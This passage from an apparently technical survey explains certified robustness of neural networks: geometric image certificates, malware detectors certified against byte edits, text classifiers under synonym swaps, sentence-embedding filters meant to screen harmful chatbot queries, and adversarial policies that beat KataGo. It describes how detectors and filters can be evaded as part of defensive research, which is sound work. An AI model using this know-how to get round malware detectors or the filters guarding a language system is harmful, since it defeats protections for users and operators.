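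Some changes, such as shifting an image by whole pixels or covering part of it with a square patch, have a finite number of settings, so a program can try them all. Doing so took Mohapatra and colleagues less than two seconds on average.

### Why interpolation makes rotation hard

A rotated image has to fit back onto a square grid of pixels. To fill a pixel in the new image, a program finds the point in the original that the rotation moves there, which usually falls between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, with more weight on the closer ones. If the point is 30% of the way across and 60% of the way down, the weights are 0.28 for the top-left pixel, 0.12 for the top-right, 0.42 for the bottom-left and 0.18 for the bottom-right. If the bottom-right pixel is white (1) and the others are black (0), the new pixel has a value of 0.18.

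As the angle grows, the point moves across the original image and enters new groups of four pixels. The new pixel's value therefore follows a curve with many bends, which differs from pixel to pixel. Straight lines fit these curves badly except over very small ranges of angles. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that an ordinary verifier would need to split the range of angles into about 40,000 intervals to get good results on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

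Linear bounds also cover images that no rotation can produce. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a verifier that certifies a set of images with a single set of linear bounds also certifies every weighted average of those images. A vertical stroke and the same stroke turned by 90 degrees average to a faint plus sign, so the verifier can certify the whole quarter turn in one step only if the network gives the plus sign the same label as the stroke.

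To reduce computation, Semantify-NN handles rotation half a degree at a time and divides each half-degree into 100 parts that share most of the calculation. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, this raised the average certified rotation from 0.008 to 10.65 degrees. A search found failures at 30.81 degrees on average, so the bounds remained loose.

### Linear bounds on every pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, obtained tighter bounds by treating the rotation and the interpolation as a single function, which avoids the error added by bounding each step separately. For each pixel, their system, DeepG, finds one line that stays below the pixel's value as the rotation angle changes and another that stays above it.

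One of their examples follows a single pixel through rotations from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians:

1. DeepG samples five angles: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The pixel's values there are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It fits the closest line that stays at or below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ for an angle φ.
3. This line is not yet a valid lower bound. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, and no pixel value can exceed 1. DeepG uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change to show that the line is never too high by more than 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
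4. It lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid bound at every angle in the range.

The lines for all pixels depend on the same φ, so the network verifier can account for the pixels changing together. The table compares DeepG with interval bounds.

| Dataset | Change | Certified with interval bounds | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
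| MNIST | Shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 0% | 54.4% |

These percentages leave out images that the network already misclassified. The CIFAR-10 network in the rotation test correctly classified 71.2% of unaltered images, so its certified accuracy was about 62.5%.

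Training networks to resist small pixel changes also helped with certifying shifts. Balunović and colleagues certified two-pixel shifts on 12% of images for an ordinary MNIST network and on 46.5% for one trained on shifted digits. Adding ℓ∞ adversarial training raised this to 77%. The gap between the two lines that bound a pixel's value acts like a small amount of noise, and a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

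DeepG is slow on larger networks. Certifying rotations of up to two degrees took an average of 528 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, and 1,652 seconds on one with 558,000. Computing the lines took only about 25 seconds, so the network verifier took up most of the time.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) made certification much faster on smaller networks, where finding the lines takes most of the time. They showed that the best line always touches at least one sampled point, because otherwise it could move closer to the curve. A program can therefore calculate one candidate line per sample and keep the best, without an optimiser. Their version, Super-DeepG, also replaces DeepG's step-by-step search for violations with a fixed grid, so a GPU can process all the pixels at once.

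DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image, while Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds, or 1.9 seconds with fewer samples. The largest speed-up on MNIST was 526-fold. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

The extra speed makes it practical to use narrower intervals, which can increase the certified share considerably. Dividing MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees into one-degree intervals instead of six-degree ones raised it from 86% to 98%. Super-DeepG also certified rotations of up to five degrees for 18 of 100 Tiny ImageNet images, at 3.7 seconds each, on a network not specially trained for rotations.

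### Smoothing over the transformation

Randomized smoothing can also add noise to the parameters of a transformation instead of to the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies a classifier against brightness changes by giving each copy of a photograph a random brightness shift and taking the most common prediction. This works because brightness shifts add up, so a shift of 0.1 followed by one of 0.2 is a shift of 0.3. An attacker's shift therefore moves all the random shifts by the same amount, and the usual radius formula applies, with the size of the attacker's shift in place of the ℓ2 distance.

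Smoothing over one parameter avoids the dimension barrier of ordinary smoothing. A brightness shift of 0.4 on a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 155. Certifying it with pixel noise would require a σ of at least 41, even if all 100,000 votes agreed. With random brightness shifts, a σ of about 0.18 is enough even if 1% of the votes go to other labels.

The formula in *TSS* allows pixel values above 1. A stored photograph caps them at 1, and darkening the picture afterwards does not restore the old values of the capped pixels. The guarantee, which is exact for the formula, is therefore only approximate for an edited file.

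Rotations do not add up in this way. Turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different picture from turning it by 30 degrees once, because the program interpolates twice. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many fixed angles (for example, 556 angles for a CIFAR-10 image) and use ordinary pixel smoothing to certify an ℓ2 ball around each result. They then prove that every rotation in between lies inside one of these balls, so together the balls can cover a range of rotations too wide for any single ball.

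The table gives their results for 500 ImageNet photographs. An undefended network classified 74.4% of these photographs correctly before any change. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| Change | Certified accuracy with TSS | Accuracy of the undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Contrast ±40% and brightness ±0.4 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur with a radius of up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 8.2% |
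| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation up to 30° and brightness ±0.2 | 26.8% | 21.2% |

For lighting and blur, the guaranteed accuracy is far above the undefended network's accuracy under actual attacks. The results for rotation and scaling are less favourable. Under the same scaling attacks, the smoothed classifier was right on only 36.4% of images, compared with 49.8% for the undefended network. Li and colleagues attribute this to the drop in accuracy that smoothing causes on ordinary images. A developer who expects only scaling would probably get better accuracy without this defence, but would have no guarantee.

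Certifying one ImageNet photograph took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. This is acceptable for an evaluation but too slow for most run-time checks.

### Camera movements

Turning a camera sideways towards a road sign makes one edge of the sign grow and the other shrink, which rotating a stored picture does not do. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for each pixel's value as a camera turns or moves, and bounds it with a method similar to DeepG's. The formula for a moving camera assumes a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a runway. If the camera only turns on the spot, the scene can have any shape, because nearby objects do not shift in front of distant ones.

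They certified the following shares of 100 MNIST images when the camera turned sideways by any angle from zero up to the one shown:

| Largest sideways turn | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

The results were worse on more realistic tasks. For a classifier used by pilots to detect whether a runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. A plane landing at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second. On networks that recognise German traffic signs, the team certified no images for any of six kinds of movement, though 178 of the 600 attempts ran out of time.

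The linear bounds include images that a camera could not produce, so certification can fail even when no camera movement would fool the network. Narrower intervals would tighten the bounds. The runway network also had no robust training.

MetaRoom, a camera-movement benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, covers far smaller ranges. Ladner and colleagues describe properties with camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. At that size, covering one degree would take about 4,000 proofs. The ranges are this small partly because the benchmark represents a movement by giving each pixel a lower and an upper limit. The verifier therefore has to allow for every combination of pixel values within those limits, as with the pixel ball in the brightness example.

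### Unlisted and combined changes

Each of these proofs covers only the changes its formula describes, so a certificate for rotation does not cover a sticker, a shadow or a different method of interpolation. For rotations, Li and colleagues blacken everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so their guarantee applies to pictures prepared that way.

An attacker might also carry out a listed change slightly inaccurately. To allow for this, Li and colleagues added an arbitrary ℓ2 change of up to 0.05 to rotation and brightness, which lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet only from 26.8% to 26.6%. But this allowance is very small, since rounding every pixel value to one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file typically changes a photograph of this size by about 0.4.

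For methods that divide each range into intervals, combining changes multiplies the number of proofs. Rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, in one-degree steps, require 20 proofs. Adding 20 intervals for scaling raises that to 400, and another 20 for brightness raises it to 8,000. Cohen and colleagues needed 100 boxes to cover MNIST shifts of up to one pixel in two directions, which took 1.3 seconds per image. They state that their mathematics extends to combinations of different transformations but report no tests of them. DeepG's ranges shrink for the same reason, from 10 degrees for rotation alone on CIFAR-10 to one degree when scaling, contrast and brightness can also change.

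Smoothing handles some combinations better. *TSS* covers blur, shifts, brightness and contrast changes together. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 32.8% for up to about 3 pixels of blur and 10 pixels of shift, combined with brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends research on combined changes beyond classifiers to networks that control a system from images.

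### Learning the change from examples

Nobody has a short formula for how snow, ageing or a different brand of scanner changes an image. A developer can instead train a generator, a network that takes an image x and a few numbers z and produces a version of x with the change applied. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and proves that the label stays the same for every z in some range. Semantify-NN has the same structure, but its first layers come from a formula instead of training data.

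Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of this kind, dist_shift, among the verification competition's 2026 problems. It places a generator in front of an MNIST classifier. Durand and colleagues describe a related method by Hanspal and Lomuscio, which represents complicated 3D changes in a learned space and verifies the network there. They call it very efficient but note that it modifies the network.

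Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, so if the generator never produces heavy snow on a windscreen, the certificate does not cover it. If some settings erase the object, then under the specification the classifier must still give the original label to an image that no longer shows it. An attacker can also submit images that the generator would never produce. Testers can compare the generator's output with real photographs, but this gives statistical evidence, and the final guarantee is no stronger than that evidence.

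### Activation patterns as specifications

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) build the specification from the classifier's neuron activations. For each digit, they record which neurons are active on the training images, and the neurons that are active, or inactive, on nearly all of them form the digit's activation pattern. The verifier then checks whether any input that follows this pattern can receive a different label, which requires no reference image or radius.

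A longer list of neurons excludes more images of other digits, but also more zeros. When Geng and colleagues kept only neurons that behaved the same way on every training image of a zero, 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set followed the pattern, but so did 20 images of other digits. Lowering the threshold to 99% of the training images lengthened the list, and 775 zeros and one image of another digit followed it. At 95%, only 376 zeros did, and no images of other digits.

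Verified patterns covered up to 84% of MNIST test images, but verified balls around the training images covered none. A new handwritten digit is usually further from each training image than the nearest adversarial example is, so a ball large enough to include the digit would also include an adversarial example and fail verification.

The weakness is that the pattern comes from the network being verified. The proof shows that the network classifies an image as a 1 whenever its neurons behave as they usually do for a 1, and it would hold even for random static that produced the same behaviour. Geng and colleagues show a test image with the true label 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1. They also combine patterns with pixel balls, which enlarged the verifiable radius on CIFAR-10 by up to ten times. Within the larger ball, the proof covers only images that follow the pattern, so an attacker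 can still use the others unless the system rejects them.

### Certifying the judge of similarity

Another option is to train a network to measure how similar two pictures look and use its distance in place of ℓp. Mangal and colleagues objected that an attacker could fool this network along with the classifier. DreamSim, a leading network of this kind, converts each picture into a list of numbers and compares the lists. In tests where people had decided which of two pictures was more like a third, DreamSim agreed with them 96.2% of the time. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that small changes to the third picture easily fool it.

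| ℓ2 size of the change | DreamSim's agreement with people | LipSim's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so at a size of 2 the attacker could make DreamSim choose the wrong picture almost every time.

LipSim is the reply to this objection. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a Lipschitz-bounded network to imitate DreamSim. If d is LipSim's distance between two pictures, changing one of them by δ obeys:

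|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

An attacker can therefore alter the distance by at most the ℓ2 size of the change. For a choice of which of two pictures is closer to a third, the certified radius is the difference between their distances to the third, divided by the distance between the two pictures' lists of numbers. If the distances are 0.20 and 0.35 and the lists are 0.6 apart, the radius is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, so no smaller ℓ2 change can reverse the choice.

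LipSim's guarantees are modest. In the version with the highest certified score at a radius of 0.14, its choice was both correct and certified in 66.4% of cases at that radius, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. Even without an attack, LipSim's choices differed from people's in about one case in seven, more often than DreamSim's did.

LipSim also still relies on the measure it was meant to replace, because its certificates cover a ball in ℓ2 pixel distance. The one-pixel shift of a striped picture in the previous section falls far outside that ball, so LipSim is not guaranteed to rate the two pictures as similar. Ghazanfari and colleagues certify only LipSim itself. Certifying a classifier over every image that LipSim rates as similar to the original would be a stronger result, but the verifier would have to analyse both networks together.

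## Malware, spam and text classifiers

Image certificates cover inputs that resemble a known picture, either in their pixels or after a specified change such as a rotation. Malicious software (malware) has to run and do its damage, and a spam message has to deliver its advertisement, but neither has to resemble an earlier example.

### Preserving a function or a message

In their classification of attackers, Gilmer and colleagues list malware and spam as content-constrained inputs. They find it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and limit the changes to it. Malware authors can alter code in a vast number of ways without changing what it does, and they consider the defender's measurements only when doing so helps them. Yet at least two papers on malware detection had proposed defences against attackers who could change only a few of those measurements.

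Some spammers put the advertisement in a picture designed from scratch to get past a filter. A certificate for an earlier spam picture does not cover the new one if the two differ by more than the certified radius.

Small changes do matter for some messages. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a fraudulent email with a bank's logo. A filter can compare the logo with the sender's address, so the attacker wants the filter to miss the logo, but the victim must still find it convincing. This limits how much the attacker can change. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program this way, so its author can change them a lot as long as the program still works.

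### Feature vectors and real files

Many malware detectors reduce a program to a feature vector, a list of numbers such as the file's size and the number of system functions it uses. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish between changing this list and changing the program itself. An attack on the list finds numbers that the detector classifies as harmless. The attacker still has to produce a working program with those numbers, and there may not be one. For images the distinction hardly matters, because a list of pixel values can be turned directly back into a picture.

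Suppose an email filter uses two features, the length of a message and its share of capital letters. A 200-character message with 40 capitals has a share of 20%, and the filter would accept a message of the same length with a share of 12%. A sender who can only add lower-case text reaches 12% at about 333 characters, but this also changes the length, and the filter may reject the longer message. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features.

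They list four constraints that an attack on real objects has to meet:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding material but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: the altered object must still do what the attacker needs.
- Plausibility: the object must look genuine if a person inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive steps that come before the classifier, such as the removal of unused code.

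The second constraint is especially hard to handle in a proof because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. A verifier therefore cannot simply check every program that behaves like the original. For this reason, Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both programs must pass.

A certificate over feature vectors can be both too broad and too narrow. The ball around a file's vector may include vectors that no working program has, and one of these can make verification fail. A simple edit to the file may also change many features and move its vector outside the ball. The radius also depends on the choice of units. Pixel values all use the same scale, but a change in file size is a thousand times smaller as a number when measured in kilobytes instead of bytes.

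Recent work still certifies feature vectors. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code while keeping its behaviour. The method removes some features and adds noise to others. Its certificate guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius in feature space, so it covers a rewritten program only if the rewriting moves the features by less than that radius. The stated confidence is also approximate, because it relies on the Wilson score interval, an approximate formula for the uncertainty in a vote.

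Exact verifiers can handle some malware classifiers easily. The 2026 verification competition included MalBeWare, a benchmark of 150 properties for three malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs and up to 1.5 million parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 121 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 29. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, proved 120 and found 29 counterexamples. The organisers had no description of the benchmark when they published these results, so it is unclear from them whether the properties match changes a malware author could make.

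Tumlin and colleagues describe a benchmark with a more explicit threat model. Its properties cover feature changes that correspond to edits that keep a program working, such as edits to parts of the file that never run. This specification is closer to what an attacker can actually do, although the proof still concerns feature vectors.

### Why ℓp distance does not fit files and sentences

Some detectors avoid hand-made features by reading a file's bytes directly, but files vary in length. An ℓp norm measures the difference between two lists of the same length, so it is undefined between a file of 10,000 bytes and one of 10,001, or between two sentences with different numbers of words.

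Cutting every file to the same length doesn't solve this. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out that an ℓp ball around a sequence of bytes includes sequences that cannot exist, because adding 0.07 to a byte does not give another byte. Byte values are also codes, and in a program 144 and 145 can stand for unrelated instructions, so the small difference between the numbers is meaningless.

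The ℓ0 or Hamming distance instead counts the positions at which two sequences differ, so it can be large even when the edit is small. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte by one place. ABCD and BCDE differ at all four positions, although deleting the A and adding an E at the end turns the first into the second.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-element deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, so ABCD and BCDE are two edits apart. It works for sequences of any length and does not treat the elements as quantities.

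### A certificate from random deletions

Huang and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to edit distance. Their method, RS-Del, makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability p. A neural network then labels every copy, and RS-Del returns the most common label.

The proof is simplest for an attacker who replaces r bytes:

1. The chance that a copy loses all r of the replaced bytes is pʳ.
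2. When this happens, nothing of the attacker's change remains, so the copy could equally have come from the original file.
3. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes.
4. If the original file received a share μ of the votes for "malicious", the altered file receives at least μ − (1 − pʳ).

The label stays the same as long as this is at least one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius, rounded down to a whole number:

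r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p

With p = 0.995 and 98% of the votes, the radius is 130 bytes. Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers every mixture of deletions, insertions and substitutions, even though RS-Del only deletes bytes. Testing every file within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the network, whereas RS-Del used 5,000.

The method was tested on MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, using two datasets. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public collection with harmless files from a Windows computer. VTFeed contains files from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products.

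| Dataset | Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Median radius as a share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None (ordinary network) | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 0.0023% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.0262% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.0555% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.2269% |
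| VTFeed | None (ordinary network) | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.0045% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.0122% |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector was both correct and certified at a radius of 128 bytes on 91% of the Sleipnir2 test files. This is surprising, because each copy the network classifies keeps only about one byte in 200. Part of the explanation is that a thousand copies together contain about 99% of the file. Huang and colleagues also suggest that these datasets may be easy, because signals such as the file's size or the frequency of each byte survive random deletion. On VTFeed, accuracy fell much more, by 12 points for a radius of only 68 bytes.

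These certificates each hold with 95% confidence, compared with the 99.9% common in image smoothing. Certification is also slow for a scanner that has to check many files. With 95% of bytes deleted, an unoptimised program took about 17 seconds to certify each Sleipnir2 file.

A malware detector can be made more robust on malicious files by making it less robust on harmless ones. This tradeoff is useful because attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to flag a file from 50% to 5% and retuned the network to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless ones, while the share of malware that the detector missed stayed at about 7%.

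### How much of a file the certificate covers

A median radius of 137 bytes and a median share of 0.0555% imply a typical file of roughly 250,000 bytes. In a short novel of that length, the certificate would cover changes to a sentence or two.

A change of 128 bytes can still matter. Many antivirus products use hand-written rules that search for particular byte sequences. Huang and colleagues ran one widely used set of rules on a sample from VTFeed and found that 83% of the matches were triggered by fewer than 128 bytes each. An attacker could therefore avoid most of those rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers. The certified radius also exceeds the median size of two published attacks that alter only the file's header.

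Other published attacks make far larger changes, with medians from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. More votes would not help, because the median certified radius of 137 bytes is already within one byte of the maximum for a deletion rate of 99.5%. To certify 10,000 edits by majority vote, the method would have to delete at least 99.993% of each copy, leaving only about 17 bytes of a 250,000-byte file. The network would have to recognise malware from those bytes almost every time.

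RS-Del sometimes helped against attacks outside its certified radius. It was tested against six published attacks, four of which went well beyond that radius. Four of the six succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the ordinary network, including one with no previously known defence, which succeeded 20 percentage points less often.

Huang and colleagues also counted edits in machine instructions instead of bytes. At the same deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 units, most of which can be several bytes long. This radius covers larger changes to the file, but a program can contain many thousands of instructions, and an attacker who writes a new program can make more than 137 edits.

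The edit-distance ball also contains files that do not run or are no longer malicious. Including them makes a certificate harder to obtain but does not make it unsound.

### Certificates against synonym substitution

A single edit can reverse the meaning of a text. Huang and colleagues give an example in which "likes" becomes "loves" or "hates". A sentiment classifier should give the same label to the sentences with "likes" and "loves" but a different one to the sentence with "hates". A classifier certified to keep its label under any one-word change would mislabel at least one of the three. The same conflict arises when a small pixel change turns one digit into another.

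*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) avoided this by allowing the attacker to replace words only with synonyms. The specification lists the permitted replacements for each word, and the classifier must give the same label to every combination of them.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of replaceable words. Take the sentence "This film is a wonderful and moving story". Suppose the list allows two alternatives for "film", four for "wonderful", three for "moving" and two for "story". Counting the original words, there are 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 180 versions, which a program could check one by one. A sentence with ten replaceable words and four alternatives for each would have 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million. A review with 100 such words would have about 10⁷⁰.

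Bounds remove the need to list every combination. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score and calls the sentence positive if the total is above zero. The lowest possible total is the sum of the lowest score at each position, so the program needs only 19 scores for the film sentence: 3 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 15 for the replaceable words and their synonyms, and one for each of the other four words. A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, so a verifier can enclose each word and its synonyms in a box and pass the boxes through the network using interval bounds. This covers every combination at once, but the bounds may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

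The guarantee depends on the quality of the substitution list. "Touching" can replace "moving" in a film review, but not in a sentence about moving house. Swaps that are harmless individually may also change the meaning when combined. The certificate does not cover added words, new word order or a complete rewrite, so it is more useful against an attacker who has to keep a particular text than against a spammer. Huang and colleagues mention a method that can cover rules for inserting and deleting words, but note that it is feasible only for small sets of rules and one type of network.

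### Boxes around sentence embeddings

A verifier can cover more varied rewrites by working with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model calculates for sentences. Similar sentences usually get similar lists. The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition uses this approach. Marco Casadio and the other designers built it from two datasets, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries that a chatbot might answer harmfully.

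According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers made each property from a sentence in the class that the network should detect. They rewrote the sentence by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. They then calculated a 30-number embedding for each rewrite and found the smallest box containing all the embeddings. The verifier had to prove that a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, labels every point in this box correctly.

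With a limit of 20 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662 (61%), even though the designers had trained the networks against attacks inside such boxes. Splitting helped considerably with the proofs, since SuperSimple proved only 161 properties without it, but SuperSimple's basic attack found all 662 counterexamples.

A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. Suppose an embedding had two numbers and the rewrites were at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1). The smallest box containing them would include the corner (0.4, 0.5), which is far from all three. In 30 dimensions, a box has more than a billion corners. The 662 counterexamples therefore do not show that 662 sentences could be rewritten to fool the network.

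The 418 proofs are more informative because they cover any sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, including sentences nobody has tried, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. If the designers had ten rewrites and the 30 numbers varied independently, the chance that an eleventh rewrite fell within the range of the first ten would be 9/11 for each number and (9/11)³⁰, or about 0.2%, for all 30. With 100 rewrites, the chance for all 30 would be about 55%. The numbers in real embeddings do not vary independently, so these figures only illustrate why a box built from a few examples can miss most new ones.

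A larger box would include more paraphrases, but it could also include sentences with a different meaning. "Are you a robot?" and "Are you afraid of robots?" share several words, and to be certified on a box containing both, a classifier would have to give them the same label. *NLP Verification* (Casadio et al., 2024) discusses the gap between points and sentences. A developer can estimate this gap by writing new paraphrases and counting how many fall inside the box.

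The designers suggest using verified networks to filter messages before they reach a larger language system. The proof would then cover the filter's decision on sentences inside the box, but not the larger system's answer.

### Making evasion more costly

Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect malware classifier can be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter. It may catch unsophisticated attackers who reuse known malware, or help analysts sort files for closer study. Such a classifier could be more useful with a proof that easy changes will not defeat it.

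Edit distance measures an attacker's effort well for some attacks. Huang and colleagues note that it rises roughly in line with the number of steps when an attack makes one small edit at a time. It is a poor measure when a single automatic step can add a large block of data.

Gimenez and colleagues define the attacker by a set of allowed transformations, which can be applied any number of times, rather than by a distance. Their detector uses features that these transformations can never decrease, and a score that never falls when a feature rises. The transformations therefore cannot lower a program's score, so a program that the detector flags stays flagged however many of them the attacker applies.

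For example, suppose a detector scores a program by doubling its number of suspicious functions and adding the number of sections in its file, then flags any score of 10 or more. A program with four suspicious functions and three sections scores 11, and an attacker who can only add functions and sections cannot lower that score. A detector that used the proportion of suspicious functions would have no such guarantee, because adding harmless functions lowers the proportion.

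This protection restricts what the detector can learn, because it can never treat something an attacker could add as evidence that a program is harmless. Gimenez and colleagues selected only 40 suitable features, compared with several thousand in a standard set, and they note that an earlier detector of this kind lost considerable accuracy.

They also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten in this form if its features are first transformed in the right way. The proof constructs the transformation from the robust detector's own scores, so it does not help a developer who does not already have such a detector. A second system, ERDALT, is designed to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. For instance, if an attacker can swap one system function for an equivalent one, the count of each function can fall but their sum cannot. Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as only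 empirically robust, because its training examples may not include every change that attackers can make.

The guarantee for the 40 features assumes the attacker does not have the program's source code. This is realistic for many criminals who buy or rent malware from its developers, since they can modify the finished file but cannot easily remove the functions it needs. The developers can rebuild the program with fewer suspicious features, and the proof does not cover the rebuilt versions.

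## Game-playing systems and language models

The malware certificates in the previous section cover only limited changes to an existing file. An opponent in a board game helps create each position the program has to judge, rather than altering an existing input. The opponent's moves can lead to any position the rules allow. Users of a language model have even more freedom, because they can type anything.

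### Closeness on a Go board

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

One stone can rightly reverse a program's evaluation of a Go position. A certificate that treated the position like an image would instead guarantee that the evaluation stays the same when one of the 361 points changes. Suppose Black has surrounded a large white group that encloses three empty points in a row. If White plays on the middle point, the group is safe because Black cannot fill the two remaining gaps at once. If Black plays there first, the group is lost. These two positions differ only at the middle point but may have different winners.

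An opponent can also steer the game far from any earlier one, so a useful guarantee would have to cover every legal way of playing. It would put an upper limit on the program's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against a perfect player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that calculating exploitability exactly is feasible for some small games but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Finding an opponent that beats the program gives only a lower limit on its exploitability.

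### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses this network to search possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

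KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacking program, called the adversary, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo:

1. The adversary starts with a random network, which encourages it to explore unusual strategies.
2. It first plays an early, weaker version of KataGo. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

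The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, which under the computer rules stopped that territory from counting, and KataGo passed without removing them. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. With a simple rule against passing too early, KataGo beat it in all 1,000 test games.

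The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's own training took. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

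| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Deeper search helps KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

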